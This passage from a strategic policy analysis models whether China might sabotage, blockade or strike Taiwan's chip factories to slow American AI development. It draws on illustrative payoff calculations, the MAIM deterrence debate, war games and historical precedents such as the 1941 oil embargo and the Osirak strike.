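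McCallion argues that a military build-up could persuade China to attack before the build-up was complete, and proposes easing tensions and buying time for new chip plants instead. McKinney and Harris also want Washington to make clear that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence. If such reassurance leads Chinese leaders to think peaceful unification is still possible, G falls and K rises without a threat. If G fell from 15 to 9, K would rise from 20 to 26 and the rival would wait. China would have to believe the reassurance, just as it would have to believe a promise of restraint over AI.

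### Making an attack achieve less

Deterrence by denial does not depend on anyone carrying out a threat after an attack. If chip production would survive an attack or resume soon after it, China would gain less from attacking, whatever Washington or Tokyo then decided.

In the example of installed and new chips, destroying TSMC left the leader with 170 units of computing power after three years instead of 800. If Taiwan could restore production quickly, and the leader's stock then began doubling every year again, the benefit of attacking would be much smaller. This assumes, as before, that the amount of computing power required is equally likely to be anywhere between 170 and 800 units.

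| Illustrative time to restore production | Leader's computing power after three years | Benefit of attacking | Best response at K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | 170 | 25 | Attack |
| Two years | 260 | 21.4 | Attack |
| One year | 440 | 14.3 | Wait |
| Six months | 589 | 8.4 | Wait |

The rival switches to waiting if repairs take less than about 21 months. Repairing that quickly would be difficult. A US congressional commission quoted by McCallion found that even an uncontrolled shutdown would damage equipment, which could take months or years to repair or replace. An industry study, also quoted by McCallion, estimated that replacing all of Taiwan's foundries elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Spare machines would help most where new ones take longest to build, but companies would have to buy expensive equipment they hoped never to use.

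Hardening and dispersing production within Taiwan would leave more of it intact after an attack. If a quarter survived, the benefit of attacking would fall from 25 to 18.75, just enough to make waiting better at K = 20. Chip factories are hard to protect because they are large and full of delicate machines. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that some of the world's computing needs depend on a single building. Separate power supplies and air defences may be more practical than stronger walls. Plants abroad would also preserve some production, without being exposed to the same attack.

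Repair also depends on what China does next. After a single strike, engineers could start work as soon as replacement machines arrived. In a longer war, China could strike again or stop the machines from reaching the island, and engineers might refuse to work there. Fast repair is therefore a much better deterrent to a limited strike than to a long war that China is already prepared to fight.

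## Escalation: sabotage, blockade and the path to wider war

China could disrupt the supply of AI chips without bombing a factory. It could stop selling materials that chipmakers need, secretly sabotage equipment, inspect ships bound for Taiwan or blockade the island. A government would probably consider several of these before a missile strike, but the basic model allows only attacking or waiting.

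### The range of options

Here, a quarantine means inspecting traffic to and from Taiwan and turning some of it back. A blockade stops nearly all traffic and usually counts as an act of war. The entries below are rough judgments.

| Option | Likely delay to American AI | Cost to China | Deniability | Chance of wider war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export restrictions on materials | Small at first, longer once stocks run out | Lost sales, and customers who look elsewhere | None | Very low |
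| Covert sabotage | Weeks or months | Low unless traced | Good for small acts, poor for large ones | Low |
| Quarantine that lets chips through | None at first | Moderate | Partial, since China can call it a safety measure | Moderate |
| Blockade | As long as it lasts, plus time to restart | High | None | High |
| Strike on the factories | Years | High | None | High |
| Invasion | Years | Very high | None | Very high |

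China already used the mildest option in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick took this as a sign that China was more willing to escalate. They think this leverage may shrink over time. That gives Beijing a reason to use it soon, although each use also encourages customers to find other suppliers.

In the Kreps and colleagues collection, Karl Mueller notes that the sabotage that is easiest to hide or deny may also achieve less. He thinks limited attacks are harder to deter than major wars because attackers expect less risk and smaller losses. Some limited attacks would almost certainly be too small to risk a nuclear response, but nobody can be sure in advance how large an attack would risk one.

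*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a threat of limited conventional success can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent. One condition is that the state making the threat has an option that would work militarily without causing the level of escalation it wants to avoid. A strike on TSMC might work militarily, but it could easily cause that escalation. Sabotage and quarantine are less likely to do so, but they achieve less.

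### Why a partial step can beat both attacking and waiting

In the basic model, covert sabotage that cut the leader's chance of success from 0.40 to 0.30 raised the rival's payoff by 8 compared with waiting, while a strike at K = 20 raised it by only 5.

Sabotage also lowers the value of a later strike. Once sabotage has cut the leader's chance to 0.30, a strike that lowered it to 0.15 would be worth only 15, less than its cost of 20. Even if the damage compounded and the chance fell to 0.11, the strike would be worth only 19. A rival whose sabotage has worked would therefore not strike the factories.

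The result depends on whether the leader can trace the sabotage. Suppose the operation itself costs the rival 1 and being caught would cost it another 20 in retaliation. With a 5% chance of being caught, the rival's expected cost is 2, the figure used in the basic model.

| Illustrative chance of being caught | Net gain from sabotage | Best response at K = 20 | Best response at K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
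| 5% | 8 | Sabotage | Sabotage |
| 30% | 3 | Strike (worth 5) | Sabotage |
| 50% | −1 | Strike (worth 5) | Wait |

Mueller considers better attribution unequivocally desirable. The example supports his view at K = 30, where a high enough chance of being caught makes the rival wait. At K = 20, though, a high enough chance of being caught makes the rival bomb the factories instead of sabotaging them. Improving attribution is therefore safest when other measures have already made a strike unattractive.

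Making sabotage less effective may not stop it either. Mueller notes that a rival has little reason not to try an attack that takes little to carry out, even if its chance of success is tiny. In the example, carrying out sabotage subtracts 2 from the attacker's payoff, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the leader's chance by more than two percentage points.

### Brinkmanship

A blockade is a poor way to slow American AI. In the earlier example of repairs, stopping production for six months was worth 8.4 to the rival. A blockade might achieve less, because the factories could store some chips and ship them afterwards. Suppose each week of blockade brought a 1% risk of a wider war, and that such a war would mean a loss of 200 for China. Over six months the risk would add up to 23%, for an expected loss of 46.

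A blockade makes more sense as a way to win a concession quickly. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) calls this kind of pressure brinkmanship, which means deliberately creating a risk of war that one does not completely control. Schelling pictures the brink as a slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, with two people roped together on it. Neither knows exactly how likely they are to slip, so one can frighten the other by stepping further down, without deciding to jump.

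This solves a credibility problem. Someone in a rowing boat who threatens to drown both passengers unless the other one rows is unlikely to be believed, but rocking the boat is more convincing because it might tip over by accident. Similarly, Chinese leaders would only need to create a situation in which a collision at sea, a mistaken radar warning or a commander's bad decision could start a nuclear war. They would not need to convince Washington that they would choose to start one.

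Suppose, for illustration, that the rival demands a limit on American AI development. The leader would lose 10 by giving way, the rival would gain 20 from the concession, and each would lose 200 in a war. The leader would then give way rather than accept more than a 5% risk of war in a single step, while the rival would accept up to 10%.

| Illustrative step by the rival | Added risk of war | Total risk so far |
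|---|---|---|
| Inspecting ships | 1% | 1% |
| Holding back chip shipments | 3% | 4% |
| Holding back fuel as well | 7% | 11% |

The leader holds out through the first two steps and concedes before the third. The rival has run a 4% risk of war, an expected loss of about 8, for a 96% chance of a concession worth 20. Its expected net gain is about 11, which is better than waiting, striking or sabotage.

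The leader would have given way at the start if it had known how far the rival would go, and the rival would not have started if it had expected the leader to hold out to the end. The crisis escalates because each hopes the other will stop first. Suppose the leader thinks the rival is bluffing and holds out through the third step too. The total risk is then 11%, which gives the rival an expected loss of more than 21, greater than the value of the concession. Yet each step looked worthwhile when the rival took it, since even a 7% risk means an expected loss of only 14.

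In this example the rival takes the same steps regardless of its military strength. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, adds a trade-off in which using more force improves a state's chance of prevailing but also raises the risk of disaster. One of his main results is that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. If Chinese leaders thought Washington cared more about TSMC than they did, they would have reason to prefer inspections to a full blockade.

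A smaller step is not always safer, because it may last longer. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional war that could turn nuclear by accident at any moment. Let *n* be the rate at which such accidents happen, *p* the defender's chance of winning and α a number that sets how quickly wars end. The chance of a nuclear exchange is

*n* / (*n* + α/[*p*(1 − *p*)]).

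With *n* = 0.02 and α = 0.05, the chance is 9% if the two sides are evenly matched. If the defender is 90% likely to win, the war ends sooner and the chance falls to 3.5%.

A blockade that neither side could win quickly might therefore be more dangerous than it first appeared, whereas a missile strike could be over in hours. But a larger first strike may itself be more likely to cause nuclear escalation, a possibility Schram leaves for later research. This seems likely for a strike on Taiwan, since American commanders could not be sure that no invasion would follow.

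### A quarantine that lets the chips through

Schelling points out that parking a car across a road leaves the other driver to decide whether to collide. A Chinese quarantine of Taiwan could put the United States in that driver's position. Chinese ships would already be in place, and Washington would have to choose between tolerating them and using force.

*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes how China might take control of TSMC without invading. In the scenario, China begins live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027 and requires ships and aircraft to stop on the Chinese side for inspection. Xi personally assures chip companies' customers and suppliers that their shipments are safe, as is fuel for the power plants that serve the factories. But insurers warn shipping companies to stay away, food and fuel run low, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300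 billion.

In August a Chinese state investment fund and SMIC offer to buy 51% of TSMC. If the company and Taiwan's government accept, Beijing will protect all traffic to the island. If they refuse, the exercises may go on for months.

A blockade that lets chips through gives the United States less reason to fight. In the earlier example, intervention was worth 10 to the United States if it could save the chip supply and −30 if it could not. Breaking a blockade that stopped the chips would therefore be worth 10. If the chips were still arriving, there would be no supply to save, so intervention would be worth −30. If the fighting then destroyed the factories, the United States would lose another 40.

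The risk of nuclear war adds to American reluctance. Schram finds that nuclear risk can weaken deterrence that relies on a defender's willingness to escalate, because the defender also has more to fear from a war. The defender may then need stronger conventional forces to make fighting worthwhile.

The quarantine would not delay American AI at first, but after the sale Beijing could decide who received chips. Collins and Erickson expect it to use that power to divide the United States from Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. It could also stop TSMC from investing further in Arizona. China could slow American AI when it chose, while keeping the factories that a strike would destroy.

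Washington could respond by cutting off TSMC's supplies of software, machines and materials. But this would also stop production of American companies' chips, so the United States would inflict on itself much of the damage it feared from a Chinese strike. Collins and Erickson think American allies and powerful domestic interests might well refuse to go along.

They consider the scenario unlikely, and it has weak points. Xi can promise that chips will get through, but private airlines would have to carry them and private insurers would have to cover them, and in the scenario most air cargo services stop. TSMC's workers might refuse to work for Chinese owners, or work badly enough to ruin production. Taiwan could give its government a "golden share" in TSMC, which would let it veto a takeover. American authorities could try to invalidate a sale made under military pressure.

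The United States could also send its own ships through the inspection zone, leaving Chinese commanders to choose between firing first and letting them pass. In the scenario, the White House has not done this. Doing so would create the kind of shared risk Schelling describes, and China could respond by relaxing the inspections for a week and then tightening them again.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

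Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, which should deter any state from making one. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which a nuclear power can retaliate even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, rivals act earlier, before the dangerous AI exists.

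In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe deterrence as a way to organize sabotage that states would be tempted to carry out anyway. Rivals would start with mild measures and discuss in advance what might provoke harsher ones. Eventually they could verify each other's projects. Deterrence would mainly target an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves.

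The main objections to MAIM, from Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, are those cited earlier from *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: intelligence is unreliable, there is no clear threshold for an attack, and there are too many targets. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with growing paranoia. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so there may never be a single moment when a state has to act or submit.

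Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. They note that the United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

That comparison has a weakness, because a company's automated research is less obvious than a national blackout. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary, argues that MAIM requires more reliable observation of a rival's progress than its proponents acknowledge. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, remained very uncertain about how much of the company's acceleration came from AI. Spies might see documents that METR did not, but they would still have to interpret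 them.

### Does TSMC solve the problem of too many targets?

Mazarr's objection about targets mostly does not apply to TSMC. Hendrycks and Khoja say the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. An attacker that could not disable hundreds of American sites might still stop most new chips by attacking one company's factories. Mueller advises states not to create such single points of failure. The United States has a large and varied domestic AI industry, but much of it relies on the same supplier in Taiwan.

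Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection from Mazarr's RAND group, that a country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well press on. The risk of losing TSMC also helps answer this objection, because that would hurt the leader much more than losing one AI project.

In the earlier example, a decisive capability is worth 100 to the leader and holding back is worth 10. If sabotage lowered the leader's chance of success to 0.30 and did further damage worth 4, pressing ahead would still be worth 26, so the leader would continue. If it expected an attack on TSMC, pressing ahead would be worth −45, so it would hold back. The threat to TSMC is therefore the stronger deterrent, provided the leader believes it.

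But relying on an attack on TSMC makes the problems of intelligence and thresholds worse. An attacker can wait to sabotage a data centre until a dangerous project is running there. An attack on TSMC has to come earlier. In the example where China needed three years to catch up, it had to come at least nine months before the leader would have reached the capability. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If it took six months, an attack launched when the recursion began would be too late. China would have to act on a forecast, with even less reliable information.

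The threat would not be mutual either, because China gets most of its new AI chips from its own factories. The United States could threaten those factories in return, but Mueller notes that a state losing the race might willingly sacrifice them to cut off its opponent's more valuable chip supply.

### When the victim is not the country in the race

MAIM is meant to restrain a government by threatening its own AI projects. But if China attacked TSMC, Taiwan would suffer first and most. Taiwan does not decide how fast American companies develop AI, so its government could not save its factories by agreeing to slow the race.

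Taiwan could stop selling chips to the United States, so Beijing might aim its demands at Taipei. Chinese inspectors could let phone and car chips through but hold back AI processors until Taiwan agreed to stop exporting them. Most of TSMC's other customers would have less reason to object than in a full blockade, and the United States would have to decide whether to fight over one kind of chip. But Taipei relies on the United States for its defence, so it might prefer to hold out.

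Taiwan's position also makes an attack harder to justify. Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as self-defence against a state seeking total dominance. Taiwan is not seeking dominance, and a strike on its factories would also hurt countries that have no part in the race. Chinese leaders would deny that Taiwan is a third country and call the attack an internal matter, but this would reassure few of TSMC's customers.

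A strike on Taiwan could carry less risk of escalation than an attack on data centres in America, or more. Chinese leaders might think it safer because it would not hit the territory of a nuclear power and no treaty obliges the United States to respond. But Schelling argues that a victim is more likely to hold back if it recognizes an attack as isolated and limited. Because China claims Taiwan, missiles falling there would look like the start of an invasion, even if Beijing wanted only to slow American AI. The United States and Japan might prepare for a wider war, and China might then attack their forces because it expected them to intervene.

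Mazarr's alternative to MAIM begins with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress, backed by better intelligence and more resilient societies. A promise that covered only sites on American and Chinese soil would leave out the factories in Taiwan that American AI relies on most. To include them, Beijing would have to promise Washington not to attack part of what it considers its own territory, and Beijing has always refused to rule out force against Taiwan. It might more easily accept a narrower promise about chip factories, without any mention of Taiwan's status.

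## Evidence from war games, simulations and past cases

Nobody has ever attacked a chip supplier to slow a rival's AI, so there is no precedent to check the model against. War games at least show how people reason about similar choices, and history shows what some governments chose.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play governments and AI companies in a race to build advanced AI. By 2024 its facilitators had run 43 games in four years, with players from governments, technology companies and universities. In about a third of the recent games, computing power was the leading factor in China's moves on Taiwan.

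This is the closest anyone has come to observing the motive that Ben Thompson describes. The idea evidently occurs to people who play China and want to win an AI race, but that is weak evidence about what Xi would do. The players lose nothing if a war goes badly, and the game centres on AI, while a Chinese leader also has to think about the economy, the Party and the army. The findings also depend on what facilitators remembered and thought important.

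The number of games is also small. Suppose that 15 games count as recent and that computing power was the leading factor in five. Even if every game were an independent trial, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 62%.

Two other patterns in the games make an attack on TSMC look less attractive. Espionage and cyberwarfare were widespread, which fits the earlier finding that sabotage can be better than a strike. Teams also often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so no country dominated. If Chinese leaders expected the real race to end that way, V would be low.

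### RAND's games about falling behind

RAND's Breakwater game is about the same decision as the basic model. Its players face the possibility that the United States or China will attack parts of the other's "AI ecosystem", by cyberattack or military force, to win the race to AGI. An attack on TSMC would fit that description, although the factories are in neither country. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the questions behind the game: when competitors would resort to such attacks, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents its findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a real government would attack.

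*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, published by Faster, Please!, gives a more detailed public account of another RAND exercise, Cyber Surprise. In six sessions in 2025, RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president in a crisis. In the scenario, they learned that China had built an AI system that could find and repair software flaws, and that American spies were losing access to Chinese networks as a result. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications. Taiwan also suffered severe cyber disruption as a typhoon threatened its chip production.

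Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". The same reasoning applies in the two-date game, where a rival strikes early because a later strike would achieve less. Many players wanted to act quickly even though they knew very little about what the Chinese system could do, or even who was behind the attacks.

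The exercise was harsher than the situation China faces today, because the United States was already under attack when the players decided what to do. The players also favoured sabotage and espionage, which are much smaller steps than bombing a foreign industry.

The players were advising an American president, as in the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues reported. A Chinese committee might be more cautious or less cautious. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (RAND, 2025) describes another, broader RAND game about how national leaders would cope with bringing AGI into their societies.

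### The CSIS games on invasion and blockade

The best-known Taiwan war games have little to do with AI. In January 2023, CSIS published the results of 24 games in which China invaded Taiwan in 2026. In most of them, American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces defeated the invasion and Taiwan remained autonomous. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and hundreds of aircraft, and much of the Chinese fleet sank.

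In 2025 CSIS followed this with 26 games about a blockade. Energy was Taiwan's weakest point, because the island imports nearly all its fuel and keeps only a small reserve of natural gas. The games also suggested that it would be hard to keep a blockade from escalating, which is consistent with the earlier argument that a slow confrontation can be more dangerous than it looks.

The invasion games began after China had decided to invade, so the players fought the war but did not choose whether to start it. The blockade games were about whether Taiwan could keep its people supplied and its power grid running, and chip factories mattered mostly as large users of electricity. No team had to judge whether slowing American AI was worth a war.

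These games therefore provide evidence about K but almost none about V. They suggest that China would suffer very heavy losses in an invasion and that the political gain, G, would be uncertain because the invasion would probably fail. If governing Taiwan were worth 60 to Chinese leaders, for example, an invasion with a 25% chance of success would add 15 to G, before subtracting anything for the damage that a failed attempt would do to the prospects of unification.

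CSIS and researchers at MIT also ran 15 games about nuclear weapons. The pressure to use them was strongest when a Chinese team was about to lose its invasion. A missile strike on the factories would avoid that danger because China would have no invasion to lose, but CSIS did not test such a strike in its invasion and blockade games.

### Four past decisions

Four past cases can help check which parts of the model mattered to real governments. They are too few to show how often threatened states attack, and people remember attacks better than decisions to do nothing. The entries below are rough judgments.

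| Case | Loss the state feared (V) | What force could achieve (p₀ − p₁) | Expected cost (K) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and the oil embargo, 1941 | Its empire and its status as a great power | Oil and some time | Enormous | Attacked |
| United States and China's bomb, 1961–64 | A hostile nuclear power in Asia | A delay | War with China | Did not attack |
| Israel and Iraq's reactor, 1981 | A nuclear-armed Iraq | Loss of the only large reactor | Low | Attacked |
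| Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | Defeat in a war already under way | Pressure on its enemies | Partly incurred already | Blocked the strait |

Japan is the most worrying precedent. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon cut off its oil. Japan had bought about 80% of its oil from America and had roughly two years' supply in storage. Japanese planners also expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's strength in 1941 to 30% in 1944.

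Japan could have accepted American terms, which included withdrawing from China, or endured the embargo and hoped for a better opportunity. Its leaders rejected both options, although many doubted they could win a long war. They attacked in December 1941 and captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, but by 1945 Japan had lost the oil, along with its fleet and its empire.

Suppose Japanese leaders thought that they would certainly lose their position if they waited and that war gave them a 20% chance of saving it. By the attack inequality, war was their best response only if V was more than five times K. They could believe this if they saw submission as almost as ruinous as defeat, because war would then add little to their losses, and a government that believes this is very hard to deter.

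American chip controls resemble the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, but chips aren't used up the way oil is. China's installed processors keep working and its own production is growing, so it faces no deadline when its computers will stop. Japan also went to war to seize the oil it lacked, whereas destroying TSMC would not give China any chips.

The United States considered a preventive attack on China in the early 1960s. The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President Kennedy, and in July 1963 he had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping it. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also discussed sabotage, a raid by commandos from Taiwan, and air strikes.

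A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese nuclear arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that bombing would probably only delay China's nuclear program. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb in October. The bomb used enriched uranium, not the plutonium American intelligence had expected, so an attack based on that intelligence might have missed the most important factory.

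This case supports those who doubt that a rival would attack TSMC. The United States was far stronger than China, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and it still chose to wait. An attack would also have been an attempt to keep another state out of the small group of nuclear powers, and *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* treats that kind of preventive attack as more likely than one by a state that is behind. But a small nuclear arsenal could not have let China dominate the United States. A Chinese leader who believed that AI would let the United States dominate China would therefore have more reason to attack than Johnson did.

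In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israeli leaders believed would give Iraq a bomb. Israel had already pressed France to stop helping Iraq, and it was widely suspected of blowing up reactor parts at a French port in 1979. Israel had limited time to attack because bombing the reactor after Iraq loaded it with fuel could have spread radioactive material. Similarly, China would have less to gain from attacking TSMC once American packaging plants opened.

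The UN Security Council condemned the strike and the United States delayed some aircraft deliveries, but Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate effectively. K was therefore low. K would be far higher for a strike on TSMC, because the attack would damage China's own economy and nearly everyone else's.

Iraq responded by putting much more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium. Historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to get one. An attack on TSMC could similarly turn a mostly commercial American race into a government emergency programme, with every remaining chip assigned to it. If that raised p₁, the leader's chance of success after an attack, from 0.15 to 0.30, the benefit to China would fall from 25 to 10.

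Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz is the most recent of the four. Iran imposed it in 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, and oil prices rose sharply. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait, including most of Iran's own exports. The blockade is evidence that mutual economic dependence does not always protect a chokepoint, so the silicon shield may be weaker than it seems.

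However, Iran was already under attack, so it had less to lose from retaliation than China, which would give up peace and a large export trade by striking TSMC. Iran also wanted to pressure its enemies, not to stop them from developing a technology, so its blockade resembles the quarantine of Taiwan more than a missile strike. Ships can sail again soon after a strait reopens, whereas a destroyed chip factory takes years to replace.

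### What American intelligence knows about China's plans

In March 2026 the United States assessed that China had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. It also judged that Beijing would prefer to take control without force, according to The Korea Herald's *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*. China's armed forces were making "steady but uneven" progress towards being able to capture the island. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win such a war by 2027, which is compatible with having no plan to start one.

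The 2024 and 2025 assessments described the growing Chinese threat without judging whether Beijing intended to act on it, according to Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat, says no Taiwan invasion planned*. The 2026 assessment added that Chinese officials recognize that an invasion would be extremely challenging and could easily fail. Brent Sadler, a retired navy captain at the Heritage Foundation, objected that Xi's intentions could change overnight and that China's military spending is a better guide.

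Sadler's objection is especially strong for an attack over AI. In the two-date game, a rival that is waiting to learn the value of V has no plan to attack today, but attacks later if V turns out to be high. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) could therefore be accurate about China's plans in March 2026 without showing what Beijing would do after an American breakthrough. It also deals mainly with threats in the following year, so it isn't meant to forecast that far ahead.

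According to Fakti.bg's *US intelligence*, the assessment lists the readiness of China's forces, Taiwan's politics and the chance of American intervention among the factors Beijing would consider before using force for unification. It does not list AI. Chips come up as part of the damage, because a war would disrupt technology supply chains even if Washington stayed out. However, the list is incomplete and concerns unification, so it might well omit a motive for striking only the factories.

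In October 2026, US officials still thought China was unlikely to invade Taiwan before 2028, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They cited delays in China's military preparations, which anti-corruption purges had worsened, and Beijing's hopes for Taiwan's presidential election in 2028. The risk could rise after the election if the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won again, especially under the current president, Lai Ching-te.

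One would expect these reasons for waiting if unification were the motive. But an attack over unification could still come at a bad time for AI. If Taiwan's 2028 election disappointed Beijing and prompted an attack, TSMC's Arizona packaging plant might not yet be open, and destroying the factories in Taiwan would still slow American AI severely. Trump says Xi told him that China would not attack while Trump is president, but The Korea Herald notes that Beijing has never confirmed this. Even if Xi made the promise and keeps it, it only lasts until Trump's term ends in January 2029.

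### How Chinese leaders regard advanced AI

Chinese leaders' public policy is mostly about using AI throughout the economy, not about a sudden leap to superintelligence. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 sets ambitious targets for adoption of new AI devices and agents, more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

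Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American idea of an AI race may rest on basic misconceptions about China's priorities. It adds that many of the companies promoting this idea want government contracts or lighter regulation. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, official policy and the constraints on Chinese industry have pushed developers towards other kinds of progress.

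The constraints make this evidence harder to interpret, because a country without enough chips to train the largest models has reason to emphasize practical uses even if it fears American superintelligence. China's discouragement of Nvidia purchases may be more revealing. A government that expected AGI to decide its survival within a few years would presumably want every good chip it could get. Beijing has often preferred to protect its own chip industry, which suggests it expects a longer contest. But refusing American chips would also make sense for a government that wanted to be free to attack, as Thompson's remedy showed.

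Chinese leaders have accepted that some uses of AI are dangerous. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes this agreement as a modest foundation for further restraint, but also says each country has an extremely negative view of the other's intentions. China's distrust of the United States raises V.

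American politicians have given Beijing some reason for concern. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese officials may dismiss such statements as campaigning or salesmanship, but if they believe them, V is higher than China's policy documents suggest. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes that AGI's effect on competition between the two countries has received less rigorous attention than the technology itself, so American analysts may not know which reaction is more common in Beijing.

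### Forecasts of a conflict

In late 2023 CSIS surveyed 52 American and 35 Taiwanese specialists about what China could do to Taiwan. Among the Americans, 91% thought it could carry out a quarantine led by its coastguard and other law-enforcement agencies, but only 27% thought it could mount an amphibious invasion. The Taiwanese figures were 63% and 17%. These answers are about feasibility rather than likelihood, and Chinese forces have had three more years to prepare since then.

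Another method is to start from the historical record. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the yearly chance of an event as

(number of past events + 1) / (number of years + 2).

China did not try to invade the main island of Taiwan in any of the 77 years from 1950 to 2026, so the rule gives 1/79, or about 1.3% a year and 6% over five years. But for most of that time China had no realistic prospect of winning. Counting only the seven years since 2020 raises the estimate to 1/9, or 11% a year and 38% over five years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the starting date, and the higher figure is mostly due to seven years being too short a record to rule out a high annual risk.

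Neither method isolates the effect of AI. To do that, a forecaster would have to estimate the chance of an attack both with and without an American breakthrough. Suppose the chance is 2% a year without a breakthrough and 6% with one, and a breakthrough is 30% likely. The overall forecast is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%. Someone who saw only the 3.2% would not know that a breakthrough would triple the chance of an attack. Forecasts of an invasion may also miss the risk of a missile strike on the factories, which China could carry out without assembling an invasion fleet.
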